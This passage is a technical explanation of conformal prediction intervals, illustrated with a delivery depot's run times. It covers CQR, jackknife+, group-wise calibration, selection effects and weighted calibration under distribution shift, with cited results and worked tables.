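The planner also has to decide how to divide the records between training and calibration. A small training set gives a model with large errors, while a small calibration set gives an erratic margin. *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026) analyses this as a trade-off between the interval's expected length and its coverage error. Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, tried training shares from 10% to 98% and found that 70% to 90% was a reasonable compromise on the data sets they examined. Small data sets still gave unstable results. On 1,030 tests of concrete strength, coverage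 at a 90% target averaged 87.5% over ten random splits, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points.

A 0.1% miss rate requires at least about 1,000 calibration records, so a planner who sets aside a fifth of the records for calibration needs at least about 5,000 in total.

### Normalised errors

Split conformal prediction corrects the rank and uses held-out errors, but like the depot's pooled percentile, it gives every run the same margin, here 17 minutes, whether wet or dry. The rank argument works for any score computed the same way for every case, so the planner can choose a score that accounts for how hard each run is to predict.

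One choice is to divide each error by its expected size. After fitting the regressor, the planner fits another model, *σ̂*(*x*), to the sizes of its errors on the training set. The score for an upper bound becomes

*s* = (*Y* − *μ̂*(*X*)) / *σ̂*(*X*),

and the bound for a new case is *μ̂*(*x*) + *σ̂*(*x*)*Q*. Suppose the second model expects errors of about 3 minutes on dry days and 12 in heavy rain, and the 18th smallest of 19 scores is 2. The margin is then 6 minutes on a dry day and 24 in the rain.

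The difficulty model has to be fitted to training errors, because fitting it to the calibration set would invalidate the coverage guarantee. Romano and colleagues regard this as the method's main weakness. A large neural network can reduce its training errors almost to zero, so the difficulty estimates contain little information. The conformal step still restores average coverage, but only by applying a large multiplier to a poor estimate. Modellers often add a small constant to *σ̂*(*x*) to keep the score from becoming very large when the estimate is near zero.

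Estimating difficulty also has a price when every case is equally hard. Wu, Leisen and Rubio (2026), in *Conformalized Regression for Continuous Bounded Outcomes*, simulated outcomes between 0 and 1, such as rates and proportions, and compared a model with constant spread against one that estimated the spread from the inputs. These are the average widths of their 90% split conformal intervals:

| Simulated data | Cases | Constant-spread model | Varying-spread model |
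|---|---|---|---|
| Constant spread | 50 | 0.511 | 0.638 |
| Constant spread | 1,000 | 0.439 | 0.440 |
| Varying spread | 50 | 0.649 | 0.737 |
| Varying spread | 1,000 | 0.574 | 0.569 |

With 50 cases, the more flexible model gave wider intervals even when the spread varied. With 1,000, it was slightly better where the spread varied and almost no worse where it didn't. The spread varied fairly mildly in these simulations, so the gain would be larger for something like the depot's wet and dry runs. Even so, a planner with few records may do better with a flat calibrated margin than with an unreliable estimate of difficulty.

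### Conformalized quantile regression

A quantile model already estimates how the limits vary with the case, but it often has the wrong coverage on new data. CQR, which Romano and colleagues proposed, uses the quantile model for the shape of the interval and the calibration set to correct its level. The planner fits a lower quantile *q̂*_lo(*x*) and an upper quantile *q̂*_hi(*x*) to the training set by minimising the pinball loss or by another method, such as a quantile forest. The score for each calibration case is

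*E* = max{*q̂*_lo(*X*) − *Y*, *Y* − *q̂*_hi(*X*)}.

If the outcome lies outside the interval, *E* is its distance from the nearer end. If it lies inside, *E* is negative and its size is again the distance to the nearer end. The planner ranks the scores, takes the one in position *k* as before, and moves both ends by that amount:

*C*(*x*) = [*q̂*_lo(*x*) − *Q*, *q̂*_hi(*x*) + *Q*].

The correction can be negative, which narrows intervals that were too wide. Intervals built from normalised errors extend equally far on both sides of the prediction, whereas the ends of a CQR interval can lie at different distances from the median, which suits skewed outcomes such as delivery times.

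For an upper bound, the depot needs only the second part of the score, *Y* − *q̂*_hi(*X*). Suppose its model predicts a 90% quantile of 43 minutes for a dry run and 58 for a wet one. If the 18th smallest score among 19 calibration runs is 4 minutes, the bounds become 47 and 62. If it is −2, they become 41 and 56. CQR adds the same correction to every prediction, so the difference between wet and dry runs stays at 15 minutes, and CQR cannot correct a model that is right for dry runs but far too low for wet ones.

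The two-sided version limits the total share of outcomes outside the interval, but not how they divide between the ends. As many as 10% of outcomes could fall above the upper end of a 90% interval, so planners can't assume it is a 95% upper bound.

Romano and colleagues therefore give a separate-tail version that ranks the lower errors *q̂*_lo(*X*) − *Y* and the upper errors *Y* − *q̂*_hi(*X*) in two lists, with miss rates *α*_lo and *α*_hi that sum to *α*. Each end gets its own correction, again using *n* + 1 in the rank, and its own guarantee. In their tests on real data, this made the intervals 11% to 13% longer. The separate-tail version also needs more calibration cases, because each list must be long enough for its own miss rate. A 99% interval with equal tails needs at least 199 cases instead of 99.

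### Interval lengths in tests

Romano and colleagues first compared the methods on simulated data with a single input. The spread of outcomes varied with the input, and about 1% of the cases also had a very large random error. They used random forests throughout, with 2,000 cases for training and calibration combined and 5,000 for testing. The intervals were meant to cover 90% of outcomes.

| Method | Average length | Coverage |
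|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 2.91 | 91.4% |
| Split conformal with normalised errors | 2.86 | 91.7% |
| CQR | 1.99 | 91.1% |

CQR intervals were almost a third shorter than those of split conformal prediction, with about the same coverage. Normalising the errors made hardly any difference. Centring those intervals on a predicted median instead of a mean, which should reduce the effect of extreme cases, didn't help either.

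They then used eleven real data sets, including medical spending, bicycle hire, crime and school achievement. For each one they made 20 random divisions into 80% for training and calibration, in equal halves, and 20% for testing. They divided the outcomes by their mean absolute value so that lengths would be comparable. The averages over all eleven were:

| Method | Average length | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
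| Split conformal, random forest | 2.24 | 89.99% |
| Split conformal, neural network | 2.16 | 89.92% |
| Normalised errors, random forest | 1.82 | 89.95% |
| Normalised errors, neural network | 1.81 | 89.95% |
| CQR, quantile forest | 1.41 | 90.33% |
| CQR, neural network | 1.40 | 90.05% |
| Quantile forest, no correction | 2.23 | 92.62% |
| Quantile neural network, no correction | 1.49 | 88.51% |

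All the conformal methods achieved coverage within half a percentage point of the target, as the theory predicts. CQR gave the shortest intervals on ten of the eleven data sets, and its intervals were on average more than a fifth shorter than those built with normalised errors.

CQR also beat the uncorrected quantile models, which is surprising because those models could train on twice as many cases. This is partly because Romano and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the quantile levels for the CQR models but fixed them at 5% and 95% for the uncorrected ones. The large gap for quantile forests therefore doesn't measure the effect of the conformal step alone. The comparison with split conformal prediction is more informative for a planner, since both methods reach the target and CQR needs much less margin.

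Other researchers have proposed multiplying the correction by the width of the predicted interval, so that uncertain cases get a larger correction. Sesia and Candès tested two such variants against CQR on twelve data sets, most of them the same as in the earlier tests. CQR had the shortest intervals on all twelve, but they were at most about 6% shorter than the better variant's. One variant sometimes gave enormous intervals because it divides by the distance between the predicted median and a predicted quantile, which can be close to zero. Sesia and Candès also prove that the intervals from all three methods approach the ideal interval, whose ends are the true quantiles, if the quantile model's predictions approach those quantiles as data accumulate.

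### Methods that avoid splitting the data

With only 50 or 100 cases, setting some aside for calibration leaves noticeably fewer for training. Three related methods use every case for both training and calibration, but they require fitting many models.

Full conformal prediction is the original method. To decide whether a run might take 55 minutes, the planner adds an imaginary 55-minute run to the records, refits the model to all *n* + 1 runs and compares the errors. If the imaginary run's error is no larger than the *k*-th smallest of the others, 55 minutes stays in the interval. The planner repeats this for every plausible duration. Because the model is fitted to the imaginary run along with the others, the rank argument still holds and coverage is at least 1 − *α*. This guarantee requires a fitting method that ignores the order of the runs, and the repeated refitting takes a lot of computation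 except for simple models.

Barber and colleagues proposed the jackknife+, which needs one model per past case. For each case *i*, the planner fits a model *μ̂*₋ᵢ to all the other cases and records its error on the missing one, *R*ᵢ = |*Y*ᵢ − *μ̂*₋ᵢ(*X*ᵢ)|. Every model then predicts the new case. The upper end of the interval is the *k*-th smallest of the *n* values

*μ̂*₋ᵢ(*x*) + *R*ᵢ,

and the lower end comes from *μ̂*₋ᵢ(*x*) − *R*ᵢ in the same way, counting down from the largest. The older jackknife adds the errors to the prediction of one model fitted to all the cases. Using the separate predictions allows for the possibility that removing a single case changes the model a lot.

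The jackknife+ has a proven coverage of at least 1 − 2*α*, so an interval with a 90% target is guaranteed only 80% coverage. Barber and colleagues constructed an artificial example in which coverage comes close to this limit, so no stronger guarantee can be proved without further assumptions. In another of their examples, the older jackknife has no coverage because the model fitted to all the cases is always worse than those fitted to one fewer. In practice, both methods usually come close to 1 − *α*. A more cautious variant uses the highest and lowest of the *n* predictions and guarantees 1 − *α*, but its intervals are generally too wide.

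Cross-conformal prediction, which Vovk introduced in 2015, divides the cases into groups and, for each group, fits a model to the cases outside it. It keeps a candidate outcome if enough past cases had held-out errors at least as large as the candidate's error under the same model. CV+, the grouped form of the jackknife+, is closely related. With ten groups, CV+ needs ten models regardless of the number of cases, and its worst-case coverage is at least 1 − 2*α* − √(2/*n*).

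These guarantees are all averages over possible data sets, and for a single data set the theory is weaker than for split conformal prediction. *PRESCCO* (2026) notes that the coverage of the jackknife+ and full conformal prediction on a single data set can be arbitrarily low unless the fitted model is stable, meaning that it changes little when one case changes. According to *Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets* (2025), the negative results for the jackknife+ also apply to cross-conformal prediction for at least one kind of score. Split conformal prediction wastes data, but the Beta distribution of its coverage holds for any model.

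Recent tests suggest that full conformal prediction's saving in data matters mainly in small samples. In Wu and colleagues' constant-spread simulations with 50 cases, full conformal intervals had an average width of 0.460 and split conformal intervals 0.511. With 1,000 cases, the widths were 0.438 and 0.439. Rounding may account for part of the difference at 50 cases. If half of those cases went to calibration, the split method would use the 24th smallest of 25 scores and give 92.3% coverage on average, close to the observed 92.4%. Full conformal intervals had 90.4% coverage.

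Hatstatt, Zhu and Sudret (2026), in *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions*, tested the methods on polynomial models that stand in for slow computer simulations. They fitted the models to 200 simulated cases and repeated each experiment 100 times. Full conformal prediction and the jackknife+ both reached their coverage targets. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow and had much lower coverage. By refitting the model, full conformal prediction kept coverage about as stable as split conformal prediction would have with 200 additional calibration cases, or twice the data.

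The jackknife+ intervals had almost the same width in every case, while the full conformal intervals varied much more in width.

Hatstatt and colleagues also showed that the guarantee can fail when the left-out case has helped to choose the model. With only 40 cases, they used an algorithm to select the most useful terms of the polynomial. When they took the shortcut of selecting the terms once, from all the data, and refitted only the coefficients after leaving out each case, the left-out errors were too small and coverage fell well below the target. Repeating the selection for every left-out case brought the coverage of the jackknife+ back close to the target.

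## Coverage in hard cases and in the cases a planner selects

The conformal guarantee is an average over new cases, and an average can hide a group of cases in which the margin usually fails. Suppose that 95% of a planner's days are ordinary and 5% bring storms. The upper bounds hold on 92.5% of ordinary days but on only 42.5% of storm days. Overall coverage is

0.95 × 92.5% + 0.05 × 42.5% = 90%.

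The bounds meet a 90% target exactly, but they miss on more than half of the storm days. Over 1,000 days, they would miss 100 times on average, with about 29 of those misses on the 50 storm days.

A group that makes up a share *δ* of all cases can have a miss rate as high as *α*/*δ*, which happens when every miss falls in that group. The depot's pooled 12-minute margin reached this limit, failing on half of the wet runs. If a group's share is no larger than the overall miss rate, the intervals can miss every case in it and still meet the guarantee. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose 95% intervals have the right coverage on average but could be wrong for every patient under 25.

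Coverage can be uneven even when all cases are equally hard to predict. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, give an example in which the input and the outcome are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. The smallest region that contains 90% of such pairs is a disc. If a planner took prediction intervals from this disc, they would cover about 97% of outcomes for an input at the mean, and none for an input more than about 2.15 standard deviations from it.

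Choosing a higher rank protects the planner against an unlucky calibration set, but coverage can still be too low in hard cases. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) points out that guarantees of this type average over the new cases.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every input

Ideally, an interval would have the right coverage for each possible input *x*:

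Pr(*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*) | *X* = *x*) ≥ 1 − *α*.

Lei and Wasserman proved that no useful method can guarantee coverage of at least 1 − *α* at every input value from a finite number of cases without assumptions about the distribution of the data. Vovk proved a version of the same result. For almost any input value that has zero probability of recurring exactly, such as a load of 412.6183 kg, a method with this guarantee would have to return an infinitely long interval with probability at least 1 − *α*.

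Vovk's proof works by contradiction. Here is a version for a depot with 500 past runs:

1. Suppose the method returns reasonably short intervals, with probability greater than *α*, for inputs in some range.
2. Narrow the range until only one run in 100,000 falls inside it. The chance that any of the 500 past runs did so is then about 0.5%.
3. Imagine a second depot that is identical except that runs inside this range have durations spread evenly over an enormous span.
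4. The two depots' records differ only if they include a run from the range, so the method returns short intervals almost as often at the second depot as at the first. Narrowing the range further makes the difference as small as necessary.
5. At the second depot, those short intervals miss nearly every outcome in the range. The miss rate there exceeds *α*, which breaks the guarantee.

The guarantee has to hold for both depots, and the data cannot show which one the planner is running, so only an infinitely long interval would be safe at both.

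The result doesn't apply to inputs that recur, such as whether it rains, because a planner can calibrate on the wet runs alone. It also helps to assume that the distribution of outcomes changes smoothly with the input, which makes nearby cases informative. Under that assumption, Lei and Wasserman's method approaches the right coverage at every input as data accumulate. A claim that an interval is valid for one particular flight or delivery therefore depends on some assumption about how similar cases behave.

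Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could give a weaker guarantee, coverage of 1 − *α* in every group that makes up at least a share *δ* of cases. A crude solution is to reduce the overall miss rate to *αδ*. Then even if all the misses fall in one such group, its miss rate is at most *α*. To get 90% coverage in every group as large as the storm days, the planner would need an overall miss rate of 0.5%, which requires at least 199 calibration cases. With normally distributed errors, the margin would double from 1.28 to 2.58 standard deviations. Barber and colleagues proved that for continuous inputs no method can do essentially better than the crude solution.

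The requirement makes intervals so wide because it includes groups that don't matter for planning, such as an arbitrary scatter of unrelated runs. Barber and colleagues show that limiting the groups, for instance to sets of cases within some distance of a given case, makes useful intervals possible. Their method calculates a margin for every group that contains the new case and uses the largest.

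### Separate calibration for each group

The simplest remedy, called Mondrian conformal prediction, is to define a few groups in advance and calibrate each one separately. The regressor still trains on all the training cases. For a new case in group *g*, the planner ranks only the *n*_g calibration errors from that group and takes the one in position (1 − *α*)(*n*_g + 1), rounded up. The rank argument then holds within each group, so each group's coverage is at least 1 − *α*.

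If the depot had kept its 100 recorded runs out of training, it would set the dry margin at the 73rd smallest of the 80 dry overruns and the wet margin at the 19th smallest of the 20 wet ones. The dry margin would be between 5 and 10 minutes and the wet margin between 25 and 30, instead of the 5 and 25 minutes it read from the table.

Vovk tested the method on 4,601 emails, using prediction sets with a 5% target miss rate. With a single calibration for all emails, the sets missed 3.64% of genuine emails and 9.06% of spam, averaged over eight random splits. With separate calibrations for genuine emails and spam, the rates were 5.10% and 5.15%.

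Calibrating each group separately requires enough cases in every group. In 1,000 days with 5% storms, only about 50 are storm days. With 50 cases and a 90% target, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point for all 1,000 days together. Vovk advises against letting a typical group fall below about 100 cases, which for storm days means about 2,000 days of calibration records, or five and a half years. A planner who wants a 1% miss rate on storm days also needs about 100 storm days, because with fewer, the rank used to set the margin exceeds the number of cases.

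The depot also has to group its runs by forecast rain rather than actual rain. Coverage can still be uneven within a group, since a storm group contains both mild and severe storms.

Reuter, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles*, measured the effect of separate calibration in automated driving. They simulated a research vehicle with separate drive, brakes and steering on each of its four wheels, and predicted how far it would stray sideways from its planned path when some of these were damaged. They combined 222 road segments from Braunschweig, Germany, with 15 manoeuvres and 10 states of damage, for 33,300 runs. A neural network with CQR produced intervals with a target coverage of 90%, using 4,000 runs for calibration and 4,000 for testing.

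| Test runs | One calibration for all runs | Separate calibration by curvature |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Straighter lanes | 94.3% | 90.5% |
| More sharply curved lanes | 84.8% | 90.8% |

With a single calibration, the miss rate was 15.2% on curved lanes and 5.7% on straighter ones, even though CQR already adapts the interval to each case. Separate calibration removed the difference but didn't shorten the intervals in general, because the curved lanes needed wider ones.

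Reuter and colleagues took the method from an earlier paper on equalized coverage, in which they found no guidance on how to choose the groups. They argue that the groups should differ in uncertainty, and that an input with a large effect on the outcome doesn't necessarily produce such groups. They scored the candidates in three ways, including a statistical test for changes in the spread of errors. A marker for runs with at least two severely degraded steering or drive functions scored highest on that test, while lane curvature scored highest on the other two measures. They chose curvature because it gave the best results when they trained the network. Calibrating by curvature doesn't guarantee equal coverage for different states of damage, and the results come entirely from simulation.

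### Groups that overlap

Mondrian calibration puts each case in exactly one group. To get the right coverage for wet runs, rush-hour runs and heavily loaded runs, a depot would have to calibrate every combination separately. Three yes-or-no inputs give 8 groups and ten give 1,024, and most of the 1,024 would contain very few runs, if any.

*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) avoids this by fitting a quantile regression to the conformity scores, with membership of each group as an input. Rain might add 15 minutes to the margin and rush hour another 4 minutes, so a wet rush-hour run gets both. Minimizing the pinball loss puts about 90% of the scores in each group at or below the fitted value, even if the groups overlap.

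An ordinary quantile regression would overfit, and in their simulations this simpler approach sometimes had far too little coverage. Gibbs and colleagues therefore include the new case in the fit and try its possible scores in turn, as in full conformal prediction. For a collection of *m* groups and *n* calibration cases, coverage in a group with share *δ* then lies between

1 − *α* and 1 − *α* + *m* / ((*n* + 1)*δ*).

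The lower limit is the guarantee, and the upper limit shows how much unnecessary margin the method might add. With 1,000 calibration days, storms on 5% of them, and two groups, coverage on storm days exceeds the target by at most 4 percentage points. With ten groups the limit rises to 20 points, which has no effect for a 90% target because coverage can't exceed 100%. Reducing that limit to 2 points takes about 10,000 calibration days. A randomised version of the method has exactly the target coverage in every group, but it can give two identical cases different margins.

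The method also works with weights that vary gradually. Let *f*(*x*) be a weight, such as one that is highest for wind speeds near 20 metres per second and falls off on either side. The aim is that

E[ *f*(*X*) · (1{*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*)} − (1 − *α*)) ] = 0

for every *f* in a chosen class, where 1{…} equals 1 if the interval covers the outcome and 0 if not. If the class contains only *f* = 1, this is marginal coverage. If it contains a function that equals 1 inside a group and 0 outside, it includes coverage in that group. If it contains every possible function, it is exact coverage at every input, which is impossible.

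*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes this formulation as a partial way around the impossibility results. The planner decides which kinds of case matter and gets a guarantee for those. For very rich classes, Gibbs and colleagues can no longer guarantee the target coverage, but can estimate the intervals' coverage under a given weighting. The method also takes more computation than split conformal prediction. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that the optimisation for each new case is sometimes computationally intensive, and suggests versions that calibrate once in advance.

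### How choosing an option lowers coverage

Planners rarely use every interval they calculate. The planner that Reuter and colleagues describe rejects a manoeuvre if its upper bound exceeds the free space beside the vehicle. A manoeuvre is more likely to pass if its bound is too low, so accepted manoeuvres can have lower coverage than the full set, even if coverage is equal on straight and curved lanes.

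A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the depot can choose between several equally good routes. On each route, a van returns within 50 minutes on 80% of runs, within 55 minutes on 92% and within 60 minutes on 98%. The model estimates each route's upper bound with some error, giving 50, 55 or 60 minutes with equal probability, independently of the other routes. The average coverage of these bounds is (80 + 92 + 98)/3 = 90%, as intended. The depot then picks the route with the lowest bound.

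| Routes to choose from | Chance that the chosen bound is 50 minutes | Coverage on the chosen route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 56% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 70% | 83.8% |
| 5 | 87% | 81.6% |
| 10 | 98% | 80.2% |

With five routes, the miss rate is 18.4% instead of 10%, even though the bound for any given route has the right coverage. Adding routes raises the miss rate because at least one bound is then more likely to be too low. If some routes are faster than others, a low bound partly reflects a faster route, and coverage usually falls less.

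Optimisation software may compare millions of plans. In *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025) explain that optimisers systematically exploit small errors in a learned constraint because they look for extreme solutions. They require the whole conformal interval to lie within the permitted limits, and prove that a plan meeting this requirement satisfies the true constraint with probability at least 1 − *α*. The proof assumes that, among plans that truly satisfy the constraint, whether a plan meets the requirement is independent of whether its interval covers the outcome. This is doubtful if some intervals are too narrow, because a narrow interval meets the requirement more easily and covers the outcome less often. Their case studies reached the target rates, but the guarantee still depends on this assumption.

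Coverage can fall far below the nominal level among selected cases. Bao, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Conformal Inference with False Coverage-statement Rate Control*, predicted house prices with 90% intervals and found that only 61.51% of the intervals for selected houses contained the price. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite a drug-discovery data set in which, at a nominal miss rate of 1%, more than 30% of the compounds that looked certain to be active were inactive.

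Selection can also raise coverage. If the depot uses one pooled margin and always picks the shortest predicted run, it may pick mostly dry runs, which seldom exceed that margin. In Bao and colleagues' drug-discovery test, ordinary conformal intervals were wider than necessary for the selected compounds. A planner therefore can't correct for selection by adding a standard amount to every margin.

### Calibrating on cases the planner would have picked

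Bao and colleagues correct the intervals by applying the same selection to the calibration set:

1. Apply the selection rule to the new cases and note the threshold, such as a predicted duration of 45 minutes.
2. Keep only the calibration cases that pass the same threshold.
3. Rank the errors of the remaining calibration cases and set the interval from them as usual.

If the rule selects the *K* new cases with the lowest predictions, the threshold for the calibration cases is the (*K*+1)th lowest prediction among the new cases, which keeps the comparison fair. On the house prices, the correction raised coverage from 61.51% to 91.43%.

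They also ran simulations that selected the 60 lowest predictions out of 200, using 200 calibration cases and a 10% target miss rate. The noise grew with the size of the expected outcome in one setting and was constant in the other. They compared their method with ordinary conformal intervals and with an older correction that multiplies the target miss rate by the share of cases selected, which here reduces it from 10% to 3%.

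| Method | Misses, varying noise | Average length | Misses, constant noise | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | 15.3% | 9.91 | 17.7% | 4.72 |
| Same selection applied to calibration cases | 9.7% | 12.09 | 9.8% | 5.95 |
| Miss rate multiplied by share selected | 4.9% | 15.10 | 7.0% | 6.54 |

Ordinary intervals missed too often even with constant noise, because the model was less accurate for the selected cases. The new method needed intervals 22% to 26% longer to reach the target. The older correction also kept misses below 10%, but its intervals were even longer.

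These percentages are false coverage rates, the expected share of selected cases that fall outside their intervals. Jin and Ren point out that this measure is of little use when there is only one new case. The rate counts as zero when the planner selects nothing, so a rule that selects the case 10% of the time would have a false coverage rate of only 10% even if its interval missed every time the case was selected. Jin and Ren therefore aim for coverage of at least 1 − *α* given that the planner has selected the case.

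This method handles more complicated selection rules, including optimisation under a budget. It swaps each selected case with every calibration case in turn, and keeps only the calibration cases that the rule would also have selected in that position. The errors of the kept cases determine the interval for that selected case. The guarantee requires exchangeable data and a selection rule that does not depend on the order of the calibration cases.

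In the route example, suppose the chosen route has a bound of 50 minutes and every other route has a higher one. The method keeps the past runs that also had a bound of 50, a fifth of which took longer than 50 minutes. To reach 90% coverage, it raises the bound to somewhere between 50 and 55 minutes.

A general selection rule requires rerunning the selection for every pairing of a selected case with a calibration case, so one chosen plan and 1,000 calibration cases require 1,000 extra optimisations. For simple rules, such as taking the *K* best scores, Jin and Ren derive shortcuts that need only one pass through the data. A more selective rule also leaves fewer calibration cases. If it would have selected only 1 in 100 past cases, about ten of the 1,000 calibration cases remain, which is barely enough for a 90% bound.

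Another possible difficulty is that the depot's log contains durations only for the routes its vans took. If the model and rule that chose those routes will also choose the next one, the recorded errors already include the effect of selection, and ordinary calibration on them is suitable for that choice. This no longer holds when the depot changes the model, the rule or the number of routes it compares.

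Jin and Ren's guarantee also assumes that the planner makes the selection before calculating the corrected interval. If the depot switches routes because the chosen route's bound rises from 50 to 54 minutes, it has made a new selection, and the correction no longer applies.

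## When conditions differ from the calibration data

Coverage can fall even when a planner acts on every case, because new cases may differ from the calibration set. Suppose the depot recorded its 100 runs in summer and kept them out of training. Its margins are 5 minutes for a dry forecast and 25 for heavy rain, and each covers 90% of the summer runs it applies to. Coverage could fall in winter, when there is more rain, roads are slower and forecasts are less accurate.

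### Changes in inputs, outcomes and forecasts

More rain in winter changes the mix of inputs. Statisticians call this covariate shift, provided that a wet run in winter is like a wet run in summer. The extra rain lowers the coverage of a pooled margin but not of margins that already depend on rain. If half of winter's runs are wet, the pooled conformal margin, which is the 91st smallest overrun, covers all the dry runs but only 55% of the wet ones, or 77.5% overall. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) points out that a shift towards harder groups causes under-coverage and a shift towards easier ones causes over-coverage.

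Slower roads change the relation between inputs and outcome, which is called conditional shift. If ice adds 5 minutes to every wet run, the 25-minute margin covers only 15 in 20 runs, the same share that a 20-minute margin covered in summer.

Worse forecasts are easy to overlook, because the weather and the roads may be the same as before. If the forecast misses a fifth of the wet runs, those runs get the 5-minute margin for dry runs. For a model that takes the forecast as input, this is also conditional shift, because runs with a dry forecast now take longer on average. A depot that calibrates with the weather its drivers recorded and then plans with forecasts has this problem from the first day. Planning with forecasts made further ahead than those used for calibration can cause it too, and the same mismatch matters for electricity reserves in California.

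| Conditions | Dry runs covered | Wet runs covered | All runs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, a fifth of runs wet | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Winter, half of runs wet | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| The same, with wet runs 5 minutes slower | 90% | 75% | 82.5% |
| The same, with a fifth of wet runs forecast as dry | 90% | 60% | 75% |

The last row assumes that every wet run in the summer records took longer than predicted, so the extra 5 minutes use up all of a 5-minute margin. In that row, the miss rate is 25% instead of 10%, although the depot followed the same procedure throughout.

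Even mild shifts can push coverage below its target in real data. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) gave more weight to test cases in nine regression data sets that lay towards one end of the direction in which the inputs varied most. Intervals with a 95% target often had less than 95% coverage, even when the reweighting was slight.

### A limit on the loss of coverage

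The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. If 20% of summer runs and 50% of winter runs are wet, and nothing else differs, the distance between the summer and winter distributions is 0.3.

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* uses this distance to limit the loss of coverage. For split conformal prediction with *n* calibration cases,

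coverage ≥ 1 − *α* − (1/(*n* + 1)) Σ *d*ᵢ,

where *d*ᵢ compares the list of errors, including the new one, with the same list after calibration case *i* and the new case have changed places. If the data are exchangeable, swapping two cases makes no difference, every *d*ᵢ is zero, and the usual guarantee returns. If the cases are independent and the new case is at distance *t* from calibration case *i*, then *d*ᵢ is at most 2*t* − *t*².

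For the depot, *t* = 0.3 gives *d*ᵢ = 0.51, so the bound guarantees only about 40% coverage, while the pooled margin's actual coverage is 77.5%. The bound is tighter when applied to the errors instead of the full data, because two kinds of run can differ in ways that don't affect the error. The distance between summer and winter overruns is 0.21 when measured in the five-minute bands of the depot's table, which raises the bound to about 53%.

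A small shift therefore causes only a small loss of coverage, whatever the model or kind of shift. But the loss is measured in percentage points, so even a small loss can be large relative to a low permitted miss rate. With a permitted miss rate of 1% and a distance of 0.05, the bound allows misses in almost 11% of cases.

The operator can't use the bound to predict how much coverage will be lost. Calculating the distance would require knowing winter's distribution of outcomes, and even then the bound would give only the maximum loss. It also doesn't show whether coverage will rise or fall. Coverage rises if outcomes become less variable, and the paper notes that the operator can't know in advance which will happen without further assumptions.

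General measures of shift are also poor predictors of how much coverage will be lost. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain classification tasks that went through the same disruption during the COVID-19 pandemic. The loss of coverage ranged from under 1% to over 70%. Three standard indicators detected a shift in all eight tasks, but their correlation with the loss was at most 0.19.

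### Weighting calibration cases by their inputs

If only the mix of inputs has changed, the planner can correct for it by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, introduced this method, called weighted conformal prediction:

1. For each calibration case, calculate the likelihood ratio *w*(*X*ᵢ), which is the probability of its inputs in the new conditions divided by their probability in the calibration conditions.
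2. Calculate the same ratio, *w*(*x*), for the new case.
3. Divide every weight by the total, Σ*w*(*X*ᵢ) + *w*(*x*), so that they add up to 1.
4. Sort the calibration scores from smallest to largest. Place the new case's weight after all of them, at infinity, because its score is still unknown.
5. Add up the weights in that order until the sum reaches 1 − *α*. The score at that point sets the margin.

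With equal weights, this is ordinary split conformal prediction, in which the new case is the "+ 1" in *n* + 1. Tibshirani and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 1 − *α* if the ratios are correct and the relation between inputs and outcome hasn't changed.

In the depot's example, wet runs rise from 20% to 50% of the total, a ratio of 2.5, and dry runs fall from 80% to 50%, a ratio of 0.625. Only the relative sizes of these ratios matter, so the depot can give each dry run a weight of 1 and each wet run a weight of 4.

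| Time beyond the prediction | Dry runs | Wet runs | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes or less | 72 | 4 | 88 | 88 |
| over 5, up to 10 | 8 | 4 | 24 | 112 |
| over 10, up to 15 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 128 |
| over 15, up to 20 | 0 | 3 | 12 | 140 |
| over 20, up to 25 | 0 | 3 | 12 | 152 |
| over 25, up to 30 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 160 |
| New wet run, at infinity | | | 4 | 164 |

The depot needs 90% of 164, or 147.6. The running total passes that figure at the second of the three overruns between 20 and 25 minutes. A margin equal to that overrun covers all the dry runs and 17 of the 20 wet ones, which raises winter coverage from 77.5% to 92.5%. A new dry run gets the same margin, which is far more than it needs. To avoid this, the depot could apply the weights to CQR scores instead.

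If rain were the only input, it would be simpler to calibrate wet and dry runs separately. Weighting is more useful when many inputs change together. The planner can then estimate the weights by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from new ones. If the classifier assigns a case a probability *p* of being new, its weight is *p*/(1 − *p*). This requires a good number of new inputs but not their outcomes, so a depot could use next month's bookings.

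Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using 5,000 random splits. They created the shift by resampling the test cases. At a 90% target, ordinary split conformal intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted cases. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true ratios and 91.0% with estimated ones. The weighted intervals were longer, and occasionally much longer when a random forest estimated the ratios.

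#### Effective sample size and infinite bounds

Unequal weights make the margin depend on fewer cases. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

(Σ*w*ᵢ)² / Σ*w*ᵢ².

For the depot, the effective sample size is 160²/400 = 64, so the 100 weighted runs are equivalent to about 64 unweighted ones. In the wing-noise test, coverage varied more between splits than it did without a shift, and the smaller effective sample size explained the whole increase.

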